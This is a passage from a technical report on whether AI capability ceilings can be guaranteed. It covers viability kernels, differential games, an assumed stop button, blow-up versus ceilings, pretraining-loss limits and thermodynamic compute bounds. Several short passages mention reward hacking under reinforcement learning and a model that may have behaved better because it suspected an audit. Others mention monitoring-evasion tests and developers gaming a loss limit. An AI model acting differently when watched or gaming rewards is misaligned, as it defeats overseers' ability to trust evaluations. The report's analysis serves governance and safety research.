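Now suppose we change only the order of events within each step, so that the developer grows under the old cap before the regulator's reduction takes effect. From (0,3), capability can rise by 3, then 2, then 1, reaching 6. The robust kernel shrinks from 20 states to 14, and none of the 14 has a cap of 3.

In this model, it doesn't matter whether either side sees the other's choice before acting, because whatever the other does, the regulator should tighten and the developer's most dangerous choice is maximum growth. In other problems, it determines whether the regulator can limit capability. Suppose a developer pursues one of two lines of research at each step, and the regulator can close one line per step. Capability rises by one point if the developer's line is open. A regulator who sees the developer's choice first can always close that line, so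 capability never rises, but a regulator who has to announce the closure first can never stop a developer who switches to the other line.

*Qualitative Differential Games* (Aubin, 1988) ranks such cases by difficulty. In a differential game, two players act continuously on the same system. For a smooth constraint g(x) ≤ 0, each case has its own version of the boundary test, which applies wherever g(x) = 0. In the table, R is ∇g(x) · f(x, u, v), the rate at which g increases.

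| Situation | Aubin's term | Test at the boundary | Growth at the ceiling in the two-line example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides cooperate | playable | min over u and v of R ≤ 0 | 0 |
| The regulator answers each move | discriminating | max over v of min over u of R ≤ 0 | 0 |
| One choice by the regulator must work against every move | pure | min over u of max over v of R ≤ 0 | 1 |
| Every combination of choices must work | winability | max over u and v of R ≤ 0 | 1 |

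When the developer's choices are random, the regulator can accept a guarantee that holds with a given probability. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) defines a stochastic viability kernel as the set of starting states from which the constraints can be met with at least a chosen level of confidence. If the developer picks each line with equal probability and the regulator has to close one without knowing the choice, capability rises at each step with probability one half. Starting from zero, it stays at or below 5 for eight steps with probability 219/256, or about 86 per cent, so zero belongs to the eight-step kernel at 85 per cent confidence but not at 90. The calculation doesn't apply if the developer finds out which line is closed before choosing.

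In discrete time, the order of the quantifiers can express what each side knows. In *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) explain that the side quantified first knows only the current state, while the other side also knows its opponent's current choice. To keep their estimate cautious, they let the disturbance know the controller's current choice. In continuous time the order is less clear, because a controller that observes the state sees the effect of the disturbance at once and can respond almost immediately.

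Mathematicians handle this with non-anticipative strategies. Such a strategy is a map α from the opponent's course of inputs v(·) to a response u(·). If two courses v₁ and v₂ agree up to time s, then α(v₁) and α(v₂) must also agree up to time s. The player's response can therefore depend on the opponent's past actions and, as *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) notes, on the current one, but not on future ones.

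Without the restriction, "for every v(·) there is a u(·)" would let a regulator plan against discoveries that nobody has made yet. The opposite order, "there is a u(·) that works for every v(·)", can be too strict, because the regulator must fix every adjustment in advance. Suppose capability must stay within one point of a planned path. Each year, surprises push it up or down by as much as half a point, and the regulator can shift it by up to one point either way. After three years, the surprises may add up to anything from −1.5 to 1.5 points, and no adjustments fixed at the start can fit that three-point range into the two points allowed. But a regulator who measures the deviation every year and cancels it never faces a deviation of more than half a point. This regulator needs an accurate measurement of current capability but doesn't need to see the developer's next move.

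Readers cannot tell from the published terminology alone which version an author means. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) defines the discriminating kernel with "for every disturbance" first, whereas Mitchell and colleagues put "there is an input" first. Liniger and Lygeros let the controller see the disturbance's current action, and call the version in which the controller cannot see it the "leadership kernel". Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use "viability kernel" for what this report calls the robust kernel, and their disturbance sees the controller's action. A claim that a capability ceiling is "viable" could therefore be a strong guarantee or almost no guarantee.

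Under some conditions the order of moves matters very little in continuous time. The main one, named after the game theorist Rufus Isaacs, is that for every state x and every direction p,

min over u of max over v of p · f(x, u, v) = max over v of min over u of p · f(x, u, v)

This condition holds if the two sides' inputs contribute separate terms to the rate of change. A continuous version of the cap model meets it, because the regulator's input affects only the cap and the developer's input sets only the share of the current cap that is used. The two-line example does not meet it, because when p points towards higher capability, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

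Cardaliaguet (1994), in *A Differential Game with One Target and Two Players*, works out what follows from this condition. Ursula tries to bring the state into a target region, and Victor tries to keep it out. For a capability ceiling, the target is everything above the ceiling, Ursula is a developer determined to break through, and Victor is the regulator. If Victor can see Ursula's current input, he can keep the state in the robust kernel forever. If Ursula can see Victor's current input instead, he can still keep the state as close to the kernel as he likes for any finite time. A small safety margin below the ceiling would therefore make up for the regulator's disadvantage over any fixed period.

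Cardaliaguet also proves that, from every permitted state, one of the two players has a winning strategy. From any state outside the robust kernel, Ursula has a strategy that takes the system a definite distance into the target by a definite time, whatever Victor does. So a regulator who starts outside the robust kernel is relying on the developer's restraint or on luck.

### What an assumed stop proves

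The easiest way to make a kernel non-empty is to give someone a stop button. Germán Marín and Jatin Chaudhary do this for AI agents in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*. Their acceptable set V contains the states in which an agent's behaviour has not drifted too far, it does not treat groups of people too differently, and the monitoring system is stable. A supervising program, the Autopilot, adjusts four thresholds that determine when the system intervenes. In any state θ, its permitted actions are

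R(θ) = {thresholds no looser than the current ones} ∪ {STOP}

They then enlarge the acceptable set to V†, which also includes every state after a STOP, and prove in a few lines that the viability kernel of V† is not empty. The Autopilot leaves the thresholds alone until the system reaches the boundary of V, then chooses STOP. Since STOP is always permitted and stopped states count as acceptable, the system never leaves V†.

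Marín and Chaudhary describe the theorem as "deliberately weak". It does not show that an agent can keep running within V. For that, tightening the thresholds would have to counteract drift quickly enough, which they treat as a working hypothesis and leave for later testing. They do not model what happens after a STOP, when people take over. The Autopilot cannot loosen a threshold it has tightened, so only a human operator can undo an excessive restriction.

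The proof uses no facts about how agents behave, so the same argument would work for any law of change, including explosive growth, provided that a stop is always available, works immediately and leads to an acceptable state. These conditions are the difficult part for a ceiling on AI capability. Switching off an agent ends its actions, but switching off a data centre does not erase what researchers have learned or prevent work elsewhere. The theorem does not settle whether any real regulator could stop all of this work, which is an empirical question.

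In the cap model, the robust kernel grows from 20 states to all 24 if the regulator can cut the cap to zero at once. If the cut takes effect one step late, and the regulator can lower the cap only by one in the meantime, the kernel grows to 21 states, adding only (3,3). A two-step delay adds no states, because ordinary tightening is just as fast. The kernel also doesn't grow if only the developer can stop growth, because a robust guarantee must hold even when the developer chooses not to. If capability kept rising slowly at a steady rate after a stop, the robust kernel would be empty.

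## What exactly is to be bounded

In every example so far, the constraint was a ceiling on capability, meaning a level that capability never passes. Arguments about runaway AI progress often concern other conditions too, such as capability never becoming infinite in finite time or never growing faster than some rate. It is easy to prove one of these conditions and believe one has proved another.

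### Blow-up, rate and level

Let I be a measure of capability. Exponential growth, I′ = kI, separates the three claims:

| Claim | Condition | Does exponential growth meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| No finite-time blow-up | I(t) is finite at every time t | yes |
| Limit on the rate | I′ ≤ kI at every time t | yes |
| Ceiling on the level | I(t) ≤ M at every time t | no, whatever M is |

With k = 0.5 per year, a quantity that starts at 1 passes 100 after about nine years and a million after about 28. It always stays finite and within the rate limit, but it eventually passes any fixed ceiling. An absolute limit on the growth rate, I′ ≤ r, only delays this, because growth at the constant rate r reaches a ceiling M after (M − I(0))/r years.

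A rate limit sets a ceiling on capability up to a chosen date. If the ECI could rise by no more than 14 points a year, its recent trend, a record of 174 could become at most 202 in two years. That would be enough for a finite-horizon guarantee. But a ceiling does not limit speed, so capability could jump to just below it within a week and leave everyone else no time to adapt. A regulator might therefore reasonably want both limits.

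### Blow-up depends on the scale

The simplest law with a blow-up is I′ = I². Dividing by I² and integrating gives

I(t) = I(0) / (1 − I(0)t)

which becomes infinite at time 1/I(0). Now measure the same system by J = 1 − 1/I. By the chain rule, J′ = I′/I² = 1, so J grows at a constant speed and is only 1 on the date when I becomes infinite. If I starts at 1, the two scales compare as follows:

| Time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
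|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | infinite |
| J | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |

Both rows describe the same system, but an analyst who plotted I would report an explosion, while one who plotted J would report steady progress. The effect of a rate limit also depends on which measure it uses. A rule that J may rise by at most 1 a year still lets I become infinite within the year.

A ceiling remains the same constraint when the scale changes. The conditions I ≤ 100 and J ≤ 0.99 pick out the same states, and the system crosses both limits at time 0.99. In general, for any strictly increasing function φ, I ≤ M holds exactly when φ(I) ≤ φ(M), so the constraint set, viability kernel and exit times are the same on either scale. This makes a ceiling a sounder target than finiteness. The boundary test for viability also needs a closed set, but on the J scale "I stays finite" becomes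 J < 1, which excludes its boundary point. The analyst would have to use something like J ≤ 0.99 instead, which is itself a ceiling.

Some changes of scale preserve a blow-up. If L is the natural logarithm of I, then L′ = I = e^L, and L becomes infinite on the same date as I. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too, and he shows that if one of two similar measures blows up, so does the other. Measures of AI capability are often dissimilar. Ord's example is a system's mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100 per cent. Perfect reliability is not paradoxical, so he compares this case to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from how something is measured.

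METR's time horizon could behave in this way. Ord points out that an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark. The ECI could too, since in its formula an infinite capability corresponds to an expected score of 100 per cent on every benchmark. An ordinary percentage score has the opposite defect, because it cannot show a blow-up. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has a practical maximum of about 93 per cent because around 6.5 per cent of its questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

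### The time round the feedback loop

Economists' models of AI improving AI often use a law of the form A′ = f(A), where A is capability or efficiency. Provided f stays positive, the time A needs to become infinite is

t* = the integral of 1/f(A) from A(0) to infinity

and a blow-up occurs exactly when this integral is finite. For f(A) = A² it is 1/A(0), as above. For f(A) = A log A it is infinite, even though A eventually outgrows every exponential. Accelerating growth is therefore not enough to show that a blow-up is coming.

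Such equations treat improvement as continuous. Ord argues that this leaves out an important delay, because an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can contribute. He calls the duration of one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. He proves that if the nth trip takes time Tₙ, capability becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite and capability would pass every bound if the loop ran forever.

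In an example that Ord takes from Ray Solomonoff's 1985 work, AI researchers double the speed of computers, which doubles their own speed. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This requires generation times to shrink fast enough. If the nth generation takes Tₙ = 1/n, the total time is infinite, and capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however much each generation adds. If Tₙ = 1/n^1.01, the total time is about 101 times the length of the first generation, and capability becomes infinite by then even if the nth generation adds only 1/n.

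A loop with a minimum duration therefore cannot produce a blow-up. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops are short, such as an AI agent redesigning the software around it, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Better pretraining methods take months, and new chip-making technology can take decades.

This is good evidence against a blow-up, but it does very little to establish a ceiling. Suppose capability doubles on every trip, and the trips take six months, three months, six weeks and so on. Capability becomes infinite after a year. If no trip can take less than a month, the blow-up disappears, but capability eventually doubles every month, which is a 4,096-fold increase each year. Bounding even the growth rate would also require a limit on the gain per trip. Ord similarly argues that if AI merely sped up research tenfold, each year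 would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, with many of the same dangers.

His analysis also shows why evidence about blow-up is hard to collect. The integral runs to infinity, so it depends on how f behaves at capabilities far beyond any that exist. Measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up unless one assumes the form of f. The time to reach a ceiling M depends only on f between today's level and M, so estimating it still requires extrapolation, but over a limited range.

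### The case for limiting pretraining loss

The argument from rescaling works only if both scales rank AI systems in the same order, but the main candidate scales in the debate on pacing rank them differently.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for pretraining loss as a measure that developers could share. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text that it has not seen before. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 2 in this case, so a limit on loss is also a limit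 on perplexity. (Here the rescaling argument does apply.)

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's own models on a fixed sample of its code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of the released models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased model had a loss of 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. If the recent rate continued, the unreleased model's successors would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

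Loss has advantages over the alternatives. It reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a developer cannot evade a limit on loss by training more efficiently, as it could with a limit on compute. Loss has also stayed in use while benchmarks have been replaced. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and Kaplan, who opposes relying on it for limits, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Early measurement is useful for a guarantee because a developer can watch the loss fall during a training run and stop before it crosses the limit, whereas a benchmark score may reveal a breach only after the model exists.

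Recent figures from Anthropic support the connection between loss and capability. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the loss and capability score of seven Claude models from June to November 2026, including three unreleased ones. From Fable 5 to the strongest internal model, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the capability score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. A lower loss came with a higher score for every pair of models except one, in which an internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly worse. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index and are not directly comparable with the public scores.

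### Equal loss, unequal capability

Older models show a much weaker connection. These figures, which 机器之心 also takes from Kaplan's charts, use the same internal index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
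| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on this index. That is more than the 16.4 points between Fable 5 and Anthropic's strongest internal model. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not reflect. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, which scores 12 points higher. Because loss and the index rank these two models in opposite order, no rescaling of loss could reproduce the index, and a limit on either would not limit the other.

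The relationship also changes over time. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all the company's progress came from post-training and reasoning models. The loss fell much faster in 2026, but METR found no matching acceleration in the ECI. Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small and that the curve may not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

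Measuring loss per token also makes it harder for regulators to compare companies. If a model's total loss on a passage is 90, its average loss is 0.9 if it splits the passage into 100 tokens and 0.6 if it splits it into 150. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into many more tokens than OpenAI's, so a single per-token limit would make Anthropic look much closer to the limit. This is probably the easiest objection to deal with. An auditor could test every model on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble a suitable dataset without much difficulty.

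### What developers would do under a limit

Developers would have reason to make their models' losses look worse than they are. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any test that contains the letter, even though the model might be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that, but subtler changes are harder to judge. For example, a company might have legitimate reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could also raise its measured loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that raising pretraining loss costs a developer almost nothing because customers don't pay for a low one, but that to lower its score on a broad capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

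A limit on pretraining would also make reinforcement learning more attractive. Kaplan considers this dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by unwanted means. In Anthropic's automated audit of four models that entered post-training together, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, had the worst misalignment score, 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, had the best, 2.67. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10 and Opus 5.5 scored 2.79. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be undergoing a test, so it may have behaved better for the auditors. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models become harder to monitor as loss falls, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning.

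Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even more capable systems without crossing the limit on loss. They also worry about what they call overhang. While a limit is in force, researchers can keep discovering better algorithms without using them in a large training run. If the limit later lapses, or one company breaks it, capability could rise quickly to near where it would have been without the limit.

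They nevertheless support the proposal because it would still provide extra time, and they expect auditors to notice blatant cheating and improve the rules. They consider a limit that misses post-training incomplete but not harmful, as long as it doesn't displace better measures. They would prefer one that also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms. This is a sensible position on policy, where a measure can be worth having if it usually helps, but a guarantee has to hold even when companies use every route that the limit leaves open.

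### A number for the target and numbers for the state

Loss, like an ECI score, does not fully describe a company's state, because it leaves out overhang. If two companies had the same loss, the one with more unused algorithms would advance faster once the limit lapsed.

No single published number is likely to describe the complete state, but the number that defines the ceiling doesn't have to, just as the car's constraint concerned only its distance from the wall. For AI, a broad index of capability after all training is closer to what people want to limit, while pretraining loss is more useful for predicting where that index will go next. Kaplan's alternative gives the two measures roughly these roles. 机器之心 describes using loss as an early warning, together with the index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

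The index has to cover models that companies use internally. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. A ceiling of 180 enforced only at release would have missed a breach of more than six points. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. This makes it riskier to set a ceiling without a margin for error.

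A limit on loss could still contribute to a ceiling on the index. As a simplification, write

c = h(ℓ) + p

where c is the index score, ℓ is the pretraining loss, h(ℓ) is the score a model with that loss would have after a standard amount of post-training, and p is whatever better post-training adds. Limiting ℓ bounds the first term. To bound c, someone would also have to show that p cannot exceed some value. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 suggests that p has already varied by about 22 points, and past variation puts no upper limit on what p could become.

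## Turning power, compute and bandwidth limits into a ceiling on improvement

A limit on pretraining loss does not determine how much capability developers can add later. Another approach starts from the hardware, because improvement at any stage takes computation, which uses electricity and requires chips to move data. If each unit of computation could add only so much capability, limiting computation would limit the speed of improvement. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) tries to use this idea to prove, from a data centre's power and bandwidth figures, that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time.

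### From the electricity meter to a growth bound

They write the speed of improvement as a product:

I′ = Φ(I) × Ψ

Here I is capability and Ψ is the rate at which the available hardware does useful work on improving AI. The factor Φ(I) represents how much more improvement the same work produces when the AI is more capable. Resource limits act on Ψ.

The bound on Ψ starts from the power supplied to the site. Conversion losses, cooling and leakage in the chips each take part of that power. If conversion loses 10 per cent, cooling takes 20 per cent of the remainder, and half of what is left does useful switching, a 1-gigawatt site has 360 megawatts for computation.

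Under Landauer's principle, a result from thermodynamics, erasing one bit of information takes at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Ordinary computers erase bits constantly. For example, a chip erases information when it adds two numbers and keeps only the sum, because the original pair can't be recovered from it. Dividing the useful power P by the minimum energy per bit gives the highest possible rate of erasure. Multiplying that rate by σ, the most capability that processing one bit can add, gives an upper bound on Ψ.

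Bandwidth supplies two more bounds. Let B_io be the rate at which data move in and out of the system and B_mem the memory bandwidth, both in bits per second. The overall limit is the smallest of three terms:

φ(t) = min{σP/(k_B T ln 2), σB_io, σB_mem}

Since Ψ cannot exceed φ, the speed of improvement satisfies

I′ ≤ Φ(I)φ(t)

To find out whether I can become infinite, divide by Φ(I) and integrate:

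the integral of 1/Φ from I(0) to I(t) ≤ the integral of φ from 0 to t

If power and bandwidth are finite and σ is fixed, the right side is finite at every date. Osgood's condition is that the integral of 1/Φ from I(0) to infinity is infinite. If it holds, I cannot become infinite at a finite date, because that would make the left side infinite while the right side is finite.

If Φ(I) = I and φ is constant, then I(t) ≤ I(0)e^(φt), so capability grows at most exponentially. If Φ(I) = I², Osgood's condition fails, and the result gives no upper limit on capability after time 1/(φI(0)).

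The theorem applies whether the power limit is one gigawatt or a thousand. The limit can even keep rising, as it does in practice. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the total supplied by any date must be finite. Anbar Jafari and colleagues overlook this requirement in a case study where reinvestment makes capital, and with it φ, infinite at a finite date. They conclude that capability still stays finite if Φ grows no faster than I. A counterexample is I′ = I/(1 − t), where Φ(I) = I and the solution, I(t) = I(0)/(1 − t), becomes infinite at t = 1.

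### The power term and present chips

At 300 kelvin (27 °C), erasing a bit takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.48 × 10²⁰ bits, the figure given in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), and one gigawatt can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Running the chips colder would reduce the energy per erasure, but even an ideal refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin would use enough extra electricity to cancel the saving exactly.

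Present chips are far from this limit. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that hardware equivalent to 15 million Nvidia H100 chips needs more than 10 gigawatts, so one gigawatt runs at most 1.5 million H100 equivalents. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to *Deterministic Retrieval at Scale* (2026), so 1.5 million could perform about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second.

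Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) suggests that each operation on 8-bit numbers must erase about 10 bits. If an operation on 16-bit numbers must erase twice as many, one gigawatt allows at most about 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations a second, roughly 12 million times what the chips can do. Forethought's own comparison, which uses 8-bit numbers and assumes more efficient chips, gives a factor of about 3 million.

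The gap also depends on the unit measured. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that a single logic gate uses between a thousand and a million times the Landauer minimum each time it switches. The gap per token of text is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰, because generating one token takes around 10¹² arithmetic operations. Some of that larger gap is due to software, since a better model might need fewer operations. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on this scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

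A growth bound derived from a power limit using Landauer's principle would allow improvement to go millions of times faster than it does on today's chips, even if algorithms never got better. A regulator could get a much tighter bound by limiting arithmetic operations per second directly.

The memory term is nearly nine billion times smaller than the erasure limit for the same gigawatt. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes, or 2.7 × 10¹³ bits, a second, so 1.5 million of them read 4 × 10¹⁹ bits a second. Of these two terms, only memory bandwidth determines the value of φ.

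However, the formula uses the same σ for a bit that a chip erases and a bit that it reads. An H100 can perform about 295 operations for every byte it reads, so one bit from memory can take part in many erasures and may add much more capability than a single erased bit. In that case, σB_mem is too low to be an upper bound. Giving each of the three terms its own constant would fix this, but would leave three unknown constants instead of one.

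### The assumption about algorithms

The argument depends most on σ, which Anbar Jafari and colleagues define as the largest gain in capability per irreversible bit processed. They give no value for σ and no reason why it should stay fixed. A better training algorithm raises σ because it gets more capability out of the same computation. An upper bound on σ that does not depend on I is enough to exclude a blow-up when Φ(I) = I.

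Suppose first that σ rises steadily with time, at the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimate for algorithmic efficiency. Let the hardware stay fixed, and let φ start at 0.5 per year. With Φ(I) = I, the bound is

I(t) ≤ I(0) × exp(0.5(6ᵗ − 1)/ln 6)

This is doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent grows exponentially. The next table compares the largest increase the bound allows with the case where σ stays constant.

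| Years | Constant σ | σ growing sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 17,000 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 10²⁶ |

The theorem still applies because every number in the right-hand column is finite, but a guarantee that capability will increase by a factor of no more than 10²⁶ in three years is useless.

If σ rises with capability, because more capable AI finds better algorithms, the theorem may not apply. The product σ(I)Φ(I), rather than Φ(I) alone, then has to satisfy Osgood's condition. Suppose Φ(I) = I and σ is proportional to I^0.1, so that doubling capability raises σ by only 7 per cent. The product is proportional to I^1.1, which fails the condition. If I starts at 1 and φ at 0.5 per year, the bound becomes infinite after 20 years. The theorem therefore no longer rules out a blow-up, though this does not prove that one would happen.

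The condition still holds if σ grows in proportion to log I, but it fails if σ grows in proportion to (log I)², by Ord's results in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

Treating σ as a function of time, as in the table, does not solve this problem. If AI drives algorithmic progress, we can be sure that σ will be finite on some future date only if we already know that I will be finite then, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove.

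Anbar Jafari and colleagues reach opposite conclusions in two parts of their paper. In their analysis of algorithms, efficiency rises with capability and can produce a blow-up "even with frozen resources", but in their analysis of physical limits, a fixed σ makes a blow-up impossible. For example, let Φ(I) = I, and let improving efficiency multiply Ψ by √I. Under the first analysis, growth is proportional to I^1.5, which blows up on fixed hardware. The second analysis uses only Φ(I) = I, which satisfies Osgood's condition and so rules out a blow-up. The two analyses are compatible only if efficiency eventually stops rising in this way. Whether it does depends on the algorithms and can't be determined from power and bandwidth figures.

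### Does physics limit σ too?

A defender of the theorem could reply that no finite machine can get unlimited capability out of one bit, so σ must have a maximum, and the theorem holds with that maximum in place of today's value. This is probably right for most sensible measures of capability, and it gives good reason to doubt that capability could become infinite. But the existence of a maximum σ does not follow from the other physical limits that Anbar Jafari and colleagues cite, which concern how much information a region of space can store and how fast a given amount of energy can process it. Those limits apply to the amount of computation, while σ describes what the computation achieves.

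Even if σ has a maximum, it may be extremely high. Forethought estimates that better software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations during a lifetime of learning, and Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, making it five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. Software could also learn more efficiently than people do, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible learning algorithm. Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude for these reasons, which gives a range of nine to 15, with 12 in the middle.

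Forethought calls this a rough research note. Its figure for GPT-6 was an extrapolation from earlier models, and if that figure were 100 times lower, the total would fall by two orders of magnitude. If software improved sixfold a year, it would take about 15 years to improve a trillionfold, or 12 and 19 years at the ends of the range.

If the maximum of σ is a trillion times its present value, φ in the earlier example could reach 5 × 10¹¹ per year, and the bound would allow capability to double every 44 microseconds. Other obstacles, such as training time, would presumably limit real progress long before it reached that rate. The theorem does not include them, so it cannot guarantee that progress would be any slower.

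Forethought estimates that chips could also become about two orders of magnitude more efficient with present kinds of technology, and about six if they approach Landauer's limit. That limit applies only to operations that erase information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo each step, could in principle do more computation with the same energy. The power term would then no longer limit computation, leaving only the bandwidth terms.

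Improvement could also level off well before reaching any of these limits. Ord lists several possible reasons in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. For example, even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what other algorithms could do with the same compute, and training data may lack knowledge that nobody has put into words. Limits like these may well matter more in practice than Landauer's. But to use one in a guarantee, someone would have to show where it lies, and there is no simple formula for that.

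### The capability scale and the statistical tests

Anbar Jafari and colleagues define a standard scale of capability so that their conditions can be tested on real data. Each benchmark has a loss L and a floor L*, the lowest loss any system could achieve. Capability starts at zero on a reference date and increases as the weighted average of ln(L/L*) across benchmarks falls.

This capability scale has a maximum. With a single benchmark, a starting loss of 0.9 and a floor of 0.6, capability can never exceed ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. Because capability on this scale cannot become infinite, no system can meet the paper's conditions for a blow-up, however powerful it becomes. The maximum also doesn't work as a safety ceiling, because a model that reaches it has done as well as possible on the chosen benchmarks but may still be improving at everything else.

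Their main statistical test uses a feedback elasticity p, the percentage change in the speed of improvement for a one per cent change in capability:

p = d log I′ / d log I

They treat values of p above 1 as evidence that a blow-up is possible. But p depends on where the scale has its zero, although they state that it does not. If I′ = I, for example, then p = 1. Adding 10 to every score leaves the speed unchanged but makes each percentage change in the score smaller. When I is 10, the new score is 20 and p is 2. Subtracting 5 from every original score instead gives p = 0.5 at the same moment. The same progress can therefore look explosive, borderline or safe, depending on the choice of zero.

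Starting the scale at zero makes the test too lenient early on. Suppose I′ = (I + 1)², with I = 0 at the start and time in years. Capability becomes infinite after one year, but p equals 2t, so it stays below 1 for the first six months. The choice of zero matters less as I grows, and p approaches 2 for any choice, but there is little time left to act once p is close to 2.

The test also becomes easier to pass as the data get noisier. It starts from the hypothesis that p ≤ 1 and rejects it only if the data clearly show that p is greater than 1. If they do not, and the growth bound also holds, Anbar Jafari and colleagues say that this "certifies nonsingularity". Suppose the estimate of p is 1.5, with a standard error of 0.4. The lower end of the one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.84, so the test does not reject p ≤ 1, even though the best estimate is well above 1. A safety test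 should certify a system only if the upper end of the confidence interval for p is below 1.

By their formula, an analyst would need about 3,900 independent measurements to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting p = 1.2 at the usual 5 per cent significance level, while the current ECI trend line is based on thirteen models. The 3,900 figure applies if measured speeds scatter by about 50 per cent around the fitted line and capability scores vary by about 10 per cent.

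Requiring the growth bound as well does not fix the test. If that bound were established, with a Φ that satisfies Osgood's condition, the theorem would exclude a blow-up by itself and the test would be unnecessary. The paper proposes checking the bound by estimating Φ from the same data by regression. But a regression curve runs through the middle of the data, so some points will normally lie above it, and none can lie above an upper bound. The data also cannot separate Φ from σ, because doubling one and halving the other gives the same predictions. And Osgood's condition depends on how Φ behaves all the way to infinity, where there are no data.

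The theorem meant to prove a blow-up also has a gap. It assumes that capability I satisfies I′ ≥ aI^p, with a > 0 and p > 1, whenever I is at or above some threshold I₁, and concludes that I becomes infinite. But capability might start below I₁ and never reach it. If I starts at 1, I₁ is 10 and progress stops at 5, the assumption holds and no blow-up occurs. With a = 1 and p = 2, the theorem's formula for the latest possible blow-up time gives 1/10 − 1 = −0.9, which is before the start. Assuming that capability reaches I₁ at some time t₁ closes the gap. With the same values, the blow-up then happens no later than t₁ + 0.1.

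### Why a finite value is not a ceiling

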